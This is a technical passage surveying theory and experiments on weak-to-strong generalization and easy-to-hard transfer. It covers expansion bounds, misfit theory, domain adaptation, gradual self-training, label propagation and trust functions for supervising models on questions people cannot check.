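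Stronger expansion removes the need for a teacher. If every set containing up to half of a class expands, and few neighbors cross between classes, a suitably constrained search for the most consistent classifier finds the true classes, though not which name belongs to which class. But if correct algebra proofs have no neighbors among correct geometry proofs, the expansion condition fails, because the algebra proofs can form a set that doesn't expand. The most consistent classifier might then separate the two subjects.

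### What it takes to check expansion

Lang and colleagues measured expansion, which earlier work had not done. Their check needs a sample of inputs with true labels, to identify which teacher labels are wrong, and a way to generate neighbors of a specified kind. For each candidate set $U$, they divide how often the generated neighbors fall in $U$ by how common $U$ is. The smallest of these ratios is their estimate of $c$.

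With enough data, this procedure is unlikely to overestimate the expansion by much. The amount needed depends on the complexity of the student's hypothesis class. Finding the set with the smallest ratio is generally intractable, so the paper's experiments used the smallest ratio among the sets produced by five students trained on different parts of the data.

In the movie-review experiment, a paraphrasing model produced uncovered neighbors by rewriting reviews without "incredible" or "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence to include whichever of the two words would make the rule label it correctly. For example, the rule mislabels a negative review containing "an incredible burden" but correctly labels a neighbor containing "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to change the sentiment.

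| Covered reviews | Measured $c$ | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted that the student would correct the teacher on negative reviews, and it was consistent with the student's failure to do so on positive ones. On uncovered reviews, the highest error was 16% for negative reviews, against a bound of 37%, and 29% for positive reviews, against a bound of 33%. The self-training theorem didn't apply to the covered positive reviews because it required an expansion of more than 0.49 from mislabeled to correctly labeled reviews, and the measured value was 0.32.

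These results are encouraging, but they cover one simple task. Five students may have missed a set with much lower expansion, in which case the true bounds would be weaker. The calculations also left out the terms for inputs where the student isn't robust.

Lang and colleagues intended the check as evidence that expansion occurs in real data, not as a test to run before training. For research-level solutions, the main obstacle would be getting the true labels that the check requires. A researcher who had a random sample of these labels could more simply use them to test the student directly, which could take as few as 59.

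### Errors with no correct neighbors

Expansion fails when every neighbor of a mislabeled example is also mislabeled. Suppose a teacher rejects 80% of incorrect solutions but accepts the 20% that use a popular but false lemma. Let the neighbors of a solution be rewrites that preserve its argument. If a solution uses the lemma, so do all its rewrites, and the teacher accepts them too. No correctly labeled solution has a mislabeled neighbor, so $c$ is zero.

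A student can then be perfectly robust while copying every label from the teacher, which makes it wrong on 20% of these solutions. Training on a million more weak labels would only make the student match the teacher more closely.

If only half of the mistakes come from the lemma and the other half are isolated slips with correctly labeled neighbors, $c$ can be at most 0.5. A student that corrects the slips but accepts the lemma disagrees with the teacher on 10% of the solutions and is wrong on another 10%. The precise bound on the student's error is also 10%, so in this case it equals the error that remains.

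Neighborhoods have to be large enough to connect mislabeled solutions with correctly labeled ones, but small enough that neighbors share the same true label. Larger neighborhoods might reconnect the region, but they could also include versions of a flawed solution that replace the false lemma with a valid argument. A classifier that is always right would label those versions differently from the flawed solution, and so fail the robustness test.

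Rewrites that make errors easier to see without removing them might be more promising for human teachers. Suppose a referee accepts a proof because it skips the step that fails. A version that spells out the step has the same true label, but the referee may reject it, which would give the mislabeled proof a correctly labeled neighbor. Ordinary paraphrases wouldn't do this because they leave the gap hidden. None of these papers tests the idea, and it can't help when the referee believes a false lemma even after reading every step.

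The successful experiments are limited evidence about whether people can supervise models beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less with their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because a larger model has difficulty reproducing a small model's errors. They warn that future models will probably have clear representations of human behavior, which would make people's errors easier to imitate. A student that predicts what its human supervisor would believe can answer consistently across paraphrases and still copy all of that person's systematic mistakes.

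Another difference may have made their experiments easier. The student models were pretrained on text by people who could already do these tasks, so the pretraining data in effect included human-level answers. Superhuman abilities might be harder to elicit.

### Other explanations for the gain

Other theories explain the student's advantage without neighborhoods. Charikar and colleagues based one on misfit, the part of the teacher's labels that the student can't reproduce. Suppose the student predicts a number by minimizing squared error, and its available predictions form a flat space that includes the truth. The teacher's error then has a part inside this space and a part perpendicular to it, and training removes the perpendicular part. If the teacher's squared error is 5 and only 2 of that lies inside the space, the student's squared error is 2. The improvement of 3 equals the squared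 difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions, so we can measure it without true labels. This result assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) focuses on examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. In an incorrect math solution, the easy pattern might be a formula that gives an obviously wrong value when we substitute a small number, and the hard pattern might be a misused theorem. A weak teacher recognizes only the easy pattern, but its label is usually right when a solution contains both. A stronger student can learn from these labels to associate the hard pattern with incorrect solutions, and can then recognize solutions that are wrong only because of the misused theorem.

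In this theory, the student learns the hard pattern from examples that contain both patterns. If these make up 5% of 10,000 weakly labeled solutions, the student has only 500 useful examples. Shin and colleagues prove a version of the expansion bound for this case, which requires examples with both patterns to have neighbors among those with only the hard one. They also developed a way to estimate which examples contain both patterns, and found that students' gains tracked the share of such examples. This suggests that collecting the right unlabeled data can matter more than changing the training method. Hard patterns that never occur alongside easy ones pose a problem because weak labels provide almost no reliable information about them.

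A third group of explanations relies on regularization, which limits how closely a student fits its labels. Even a network with random, fixed features can sometimes outperform its teacher. If training fits the strongest patterns first and stops before it fits the weaker ones, the student may avoid learning the teacher's errors when those errors lie mostly in the weaker patterns. This requires the correct labels to depend mainly on the strong patterns.

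Yao and colleagues accept that a student can gain without pretraining in such settings, but argue that pretraining is central for language models. In their theory, the true label depends on the input's position along one unknown direction, through a function with no linear or quadratic trend. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. From this start, the student fails to learn with an amount of data proportional to the dimension, even if every label is correct.

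Pretraining helps by giving the student a starting direction much closer to the truth. Let $w$ be the student's direction and $v_*$ the right one. Near $v_*$, the slope of the training loss on weak labels satisfies

$$\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-v_*\rangle\ge\mu\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\|w-v_*\|,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the pull toward the truth and $\phi$ measures the bias from the teacher's mistakes. As long as the student is farther than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth, training moves it closer. Within that distance, the teacher's bias can cancel the pull, so the theory predicts that improvement will level off.

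The size of the favorable region is uncertain. In three worked examples, the proof guarantees it only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, but the region extended to about 50 degrees in simulations. The theory also assumes that pretraining has made the relevant direction prominent. If it has made a popular misconception more prominent than the truth, the student may start closer to the wrong direction.

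### Choosing a teacher

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several weak teachers can be the wrong one to choose. The best choice depends on how much of each teacher's error the student inherits.

In the squared-error setting of the misfit theory, a less accurate teacher can be more useful. For example, one teacher might have an error of 5, of which only 1 lies in the space the student can represent, while another has an error of 3, all within that space. If the student can represent the truth, its error is 1 after learning from the first teacher and 3 after learning from the second.

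This also affects how to combine teachers. The section on coherence showed that agreement between three independent judges was enough to estimate their accuracy. But even complete knowledge of the teachers' errors and their correlations doesn't determine how much of that error the student will inherit. Li and Cai prove that the weights that give the most accurate combined labels can make the student's error above its unavoidable minimum arbitrarily many times larger than the best weights would.

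Unlabeled data can't settle the question either. In one of their examples, $u$, $z$ and $v$ are independent coin flips with values of $+1$ or $-1$, and the student can use only $u$ and $z$. The first teacher predicts $2u+z+v$, so the student learns $2u+z$. The truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or its exact opposite. The inputs, the teacher's labels and the student are identical in both cases, but the errors differ:

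| Truth | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12u+v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac12u-v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes the predictions worse in the first case and better in the second. With a second teacher that predicts $-2u+z-v$, the best mixture gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. Any method without trusted labels must get the direction of the effect wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

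A few trusted labels may be enough to resolve this. To choose weights for $m$ teachers, we need to know how the truth relates to the differences between their students' predictions, and these differences span at most $m-1$ directions. With five teachers, there are at most four directions to estimate, even if the student uses 4,096 features. If we also know how the teachers were trained, there may be fewer. The result assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, as with ridge regression on fixed activations. It doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a language model.

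Teacher and student can also learn the same spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. Suppose most of the graded algebra proofs are correct and most of the graded geometry proofs are incorrect. A teacher trained on them may learn to judge correctness partly by whether a proof is algebra, and its student may learn to do the same.

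*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes this problem in a simplified model of fine-tuning. The student's extra error depends on whether the teacher's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data contain such groups in the same proportions as the test data. It also depends on how similarly the two models represent the groups, and less similar pairs can do better. A researcher can often adjust the mix of algebra and geometry in the unlabeled data without knowing which proofs are correct. But this works only for groups that the researcher can identify and whose proportions in eventual use are known.

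## When only the easy questions have labels

A researcher can correct for too much algebra in the data because some algebra and some geometry proofs have labels. Correcting for difficulty is harder because labels exist only where people can check the answer. This breaks classical semi-supervised theory's assumption that labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution.

Domain adaptation is the part of learning theory that deals with this mismatch. The learner gets labeled examples from a source distribution $p_S$ and unlabeled examples from a target distribution $p_T$, and only its error on the target counts. The most common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the labeling rule stays the same:

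$$p_S(x)\ne p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).$$

For the text of a solution, this holds almost by definition, since moving a proof from a textbook to a research paper doesn't change whether it is correct. It is less certain for activations. If a model can't follow hard proofs, a flawed proof from a research paper may produce much the same activation as a correct one from a textbook, and the labeling rule then changes along with the inputs.

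### Reweighting requires overlap

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each labeled example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. Suppose 90% of the graded solutions are short and 10% are medium-length, while the target solutions are half short and half medium. Each short solution then gets a weight of 0.56 and each medium one a weight of 5. If a probe is wrong on 2% of short solutions and 20% of medium ones, its unweighted error on the graded solutions is 3.8%, but its weighted error is 11%, which matches its error on the target solutions.

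If the target consists of long manuscripts and none of them has a label, $p_S(x)$ is zero and there is nothing to reweight. A very small overlap helps little. If only one graded solution in a thousand resembles half of the target, then in a sample of a thousand labels, about one example carries half of the total weight.

### Two rules that fit every easy question

Suppose a model's activations contain two directions, A and B. One tracks whether a solution is correct and the other tracks whether a referee would believe it, but the researcher doesn't know which is which. Referees catch every mistake in solutions to the exercises, so A and B agree on all of those solutions. They differ on 40% of research-level solutions.

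A learner gets the same data whichever rule is correct, so its error rates on the hard solutions under the two rules add up to at least 40%, and at least one is 20% or more. More graded exercises or ungraded manuscripts can't change this.

Covariate shift holds in this example, and some linear classifier is perfect on both easy and hard solutions, so these two assumptions are not enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with pairs of rules that disagree on every target input. Any learner, however much data it gets, has an error of at least 50% with probability at least 50% under one of the two rules.

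An earlier result, from 2006, shows what would be enough. For every classifier $h$ in the class,

$$|\mathrm{err}_T(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\le\lambda+d.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier achieves on the two distributions. To find $d$, we take the two classifiers in the class whose rate of disagreement differs most between the source and the target, and double that difference. If both quantities are small, a classifier that does well on the exercises also does well on the manuscripts. In the example, $\lambda$ is zero, but $d$ is at least 0.8 because A and B always agree on exercises and disagree on 40% of manuscripts. Unlabeled data is enough to estimate $d$, but $\lambda$ depends on the missing labels.

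A small $d$ is not enough by itself either. For example, solutions could lie at numbered positions along a line, with graded ones at the odd positions, all incorrect, and ungraded ones at the even positions, all correct. A classifier with a single threshold can barely separate the two sets, so $d$ is small. Covariate shift holds because no position occurs in both sets, yet the best threshold for the graded solutions is wrong on nearly all the ungraded ones. Activations almost never repeat exactly, so assuming covariate shift rules out just as little for them.

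Ben-David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, where reweighting lowers the target error from 100% to zero in one task and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

Unlabeled target data can still help under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where the total amount of data must grow with the number of possible inputs, but most of it can be unlabeled examples from the target. The number of labels needed then depends only on the VC dimension, as in ordinary supervised learning.

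### A path of small steps

One such assumption is that easy questions turn into hard ones gradually. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analyzed a method that follows the change:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled source.
2. Use it to produce pseudolabels for unlabeled data that differs slightly from the source.
3. Train a new classifier on these pseudolabels, with a limit on the size of its weights.
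4. Repeat with data that is slightly further away, until reaching the target.

The theorem assumes that some linear classifier separates most of the data at every stage with a margin $\gamma$, and that the share of correct solutions stays constant. Between stages, no example may move farther than a distance $\rho$, which must be smaller than $\gamma$. If the first classifier has a loss of $\alpha_0$, which is at least its error rate, then with $n$ unlabeled examples per stage the loss after $T$ steps is at most

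$$\beta^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log T}{n}}\right)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}.$$

If each step moves examples by a fifth of the margin, $\beta$ is 2.5. With an initial loss of 0.1% and unlimited unlabeled data, the bound is 3.9% after three steps, 24% after five and 61% after six. Smaller steps don't solve the problem, because $\beta$ never falls below 2 and there are more steps to take.

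Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence in which the loss does grow exponentially, from 0.1% to 50% in 20 steps, even with unlimited unlabeled data. But if the first classifier is perfect and a perfect classifier exists at every stage, the loss stays at zero.

In *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) proved a bound that grows more slowly:

$$\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

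where $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial error and $\Delta$ is the average distance between neighboring stages. Errors now add up instead of multiplying, but the bound includes the whole length of the path, $T\Delta$, even when the first classifier is perfect. More unlabeled data doesn't reduce that term.

Both theorems measure distance using the labels. A researcher can see how activations change from exercises to research papers, but not how they change for correct and incorrect solutions separately.

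Real data can change gradually enough for the method to help. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from American high school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. Its accuracy was 98% on other photos from those years and 75% on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photos raised accuracy on them to 77%, while going through the years in between raised it to 84%. Without a limit on the weights, the gradual method also reached only 77%, because a classifier can fit its own pseudolabels perfectly without changing.

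They also tried mixing a growing share of target images into the source. This didn't help, because each new image was still far from the old ones. Similarly, adding a few more research papers to a set of exercises each week wouldn't make a gradual path from one to the other. The researcher would need problems of intermediate difficulty.

Arithmetic provides such a path. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though the researchers gave it no more correct answers and didn't filter its own. This resembles the favorable case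 in the theory, where there is almost no initial error to multiply.

On multiplication and maze-solving tasks, mistakes accumulated and the unfiltered method failed. Lee and colleagues fixed this by filtering answers by length and majority vote.

### Labels that spread through connected groups

Easy and hard examples may also be connected without forming a sequence of stages. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) divides the data into subpopulations, each with an easy part and a hard part that share a true label. One subpopulation might contain correct proofs by induction, with easy ones from exercises and hard ones from research papers. The expansion condition from the previous section must hold within each subpopulation, so that chains of neighbors lead from the easy proofs to the hard ones.

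The learner considers only classifiers that rarely change their answer between neighbors, and picks the one that best agrees with a teacher on the easy data. The teacher can be wrong about every hard example. On the easy part of each subpopulation, it only has to give the right label more often than any other, by a margin $\gamma$. The error on the target is then at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right\}\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

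Here $c$ is the expansion factor, and $\mu$ limits how often the true label changes between an input and its permitted variations. The number $r$ limits how much more common a subpopulation can be in the target than in the source.

For a teacher that is 80% accurate on the easy part of every subpopulation ($\gamma=0.6$), with $c=2$ and $\mu=0.1\%$, the bound is 4% if subpopulations are equally common among the easy and hard questions. If some are five times as common among the hard questions, the bound is 20%. With $\mu=1\%$ and equal shares, it is 40%.

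If a new proof technique has no easy examples, $r$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. A flawed hard proof whose neighbors are correct easy proofs is more dangerous. It violates the assumption that neighbors share a label, so the label "correct" may spread to the flawed proof.

Cai and colleagues tested a method that enforces consistency between altered versions of an image. When the target contained new subtypes of each category, this method performed more than 8% better than methods that make the source and target distributions look alike.

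### Do models carry easy lessons to hard questions?

Language models may not need a path at all if easy labels are enough to locate a concept that they already apply to hard questions. Early results favored this view. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used prompts, linear probes and fine-tuning to train models on easy questions. They measured accuracy on hard questions as a share of what hard training data would have achieved:

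$$\frac{\text{easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{hard}-\text{untrained}}.$$

For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, this share was usually between 70% and 100% on four sets of questions. Easy labels were even better than hard ones when the hard ones cost twice as much or contained twice as many mistakes, as long as at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy questions bring out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills.

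Their results weakened as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, prompts with eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit of college examples, and those with third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by measuring difficulty differently. They collected the answers of thousands of language models and fitted the formula

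$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is a model's ability and $\beta_i$ a question's difficulty. They then sorted six benchmarks into ten levels each and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time.

Training helped most at neighboring difficulty levels, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models did worse than they had without training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on slightly harder ones, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty range.

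Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a hard question. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty had almost no correlation with their own measure of difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. Questions that people find hard can be easy for models, so in some of the earlier tests, the easy and hard questions may have differed only slightly in difficulty for the model.

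The two studies also report different quantities. If hard training data adds 2 percentage points and easy data adds 1.5, Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovers 75% of the gain from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of 1.5 points. Some levels contained only about a hundred questions, and the models were already instruction-tuned, so they may have had little to gain from any training, though that doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes fell.

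A change of format can matter more than a change of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on 802 simpler planning problems improved on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in another representation, the benefit was almost zero or negative. Research papers differ from exercises in both form and difficulty, so applying a model trained on exercises to papers involves both changes.

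### Weak teachers on unfamiliar questions

Weak labels cover the hard questions, but the teacher that produces them may have learned only from easy ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photos and used it to label photos with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of them, the strong student was less accurate than its teacher. Results were similar when the images came from new wildlife cameras, new hospitals or later years. On these tasks, students recovered on average 1.8% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels, compared with about 61% on ordinary photos.

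The RAVEN method uses several weak teachers. The student first learns from the images on which all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and adjusting each teacher's weight, to reduce the difference between the student's predictions and the teachers' combined labels. With three teachers, RAVEN recovered 16% of the gap on average, and it usually gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight without seeing any true labels.

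But the teachers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting values, so the student could learn any mistake they shared in the first phase.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use easy labels to learn when a teacher is right. The teacher answers labeled questions, and a small neural network learns to predict from its last activation whether each answer is correct. The teacher then answers the unlabeled target questions, and the student trains only on the answers with the highest scores. The table shows accuracy in percent for models from the Qwen3 family:

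| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, five tests | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, the network learned from MATH, a collection of problems whose answers are widely available, and then chose among the teacher's solutions to the harder problems in Omni-MATH. Only 69% of the answers it chose were correct, but the student trained on them recovered 91% of the gain from true labels. A student trained on randomly chosen weak labels recovered 84%, so the network's selection accounts for only a small part of the result.

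The gain from filtering was much larger in chess, and a chain of students, each teaching the next, reached 48.2%. But the labeled and unlabeled puzzles came from the same source, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when the two differ. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved a trust function to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, it became less reliable.

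The filter also favored easier chess puzzles and did much the same in mathematics. This keeps the labels clean, but the student still has to generalize from the easier questions to the harder ones on its own. The example with directions A and B also applies to the trust function, because it is a classifier trained on easy questions. If the teacher's convincing answers were always correct in the labeled data, it could learn to trust any convincing answer.

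Uzunoğlu and colleagues give a method for choosing how strict the filter should be, but it requires some labels from the target. Suppose 5% of the trusted answers in a checked sample are wrong. By the bound they use, a researcher needs about 600 checked answers to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 10%. Checking that many would take First Proof's reviewers twelve meetings.

### What counted as hard

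| Study | How the target differed from the labeled data | Source of the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Higher grade level, more reasoning steps, longer text or higher expert ratings | Published answer keys |
| Kordi and colleagues | More language models failed | Published answer keys |
| Lee and colleagues | More digits, longer strings or larger mazes | Exact computation |
| Jeon and colleagues | Distorted images, new places and times, or different kinds of text | Existing dataset labels |
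| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Other tests or harder mathematics | Published answer keys |

All of these transfer tests used questions that people could label. A 100-digit sum is outside the model's labeled training data, but anyone with a computer can check it. The same limit applies to the probes discussed earlier that learned from number comparisons and then detected malicious commands. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that their models had seen the test questions during pretraining, so some of the apparent transfer could be memorization.

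Chess comes closest to an exception, because engines play far better than people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the engine Stockfish to check moves that the trust function accepted but the answer key marked as wrong, and 66.1% of these moves led to a winning mate. A similar check could test transfer from puzzles that people can solve to positions that only an engine can judge.

Lean could play the same role in mathematics. A researcher could train a probe on graded exercises and test it on AI-written manuscripts with Lean certificates. But certified proofs are all correct, so a probe that accepted everything would get a perfect score. The test would also need flawed manuscripts, preferably with mistakes that nobody planted. OpenAI's October release contained seventeen known cases. If a probe caught twelve of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 44% to 90%.
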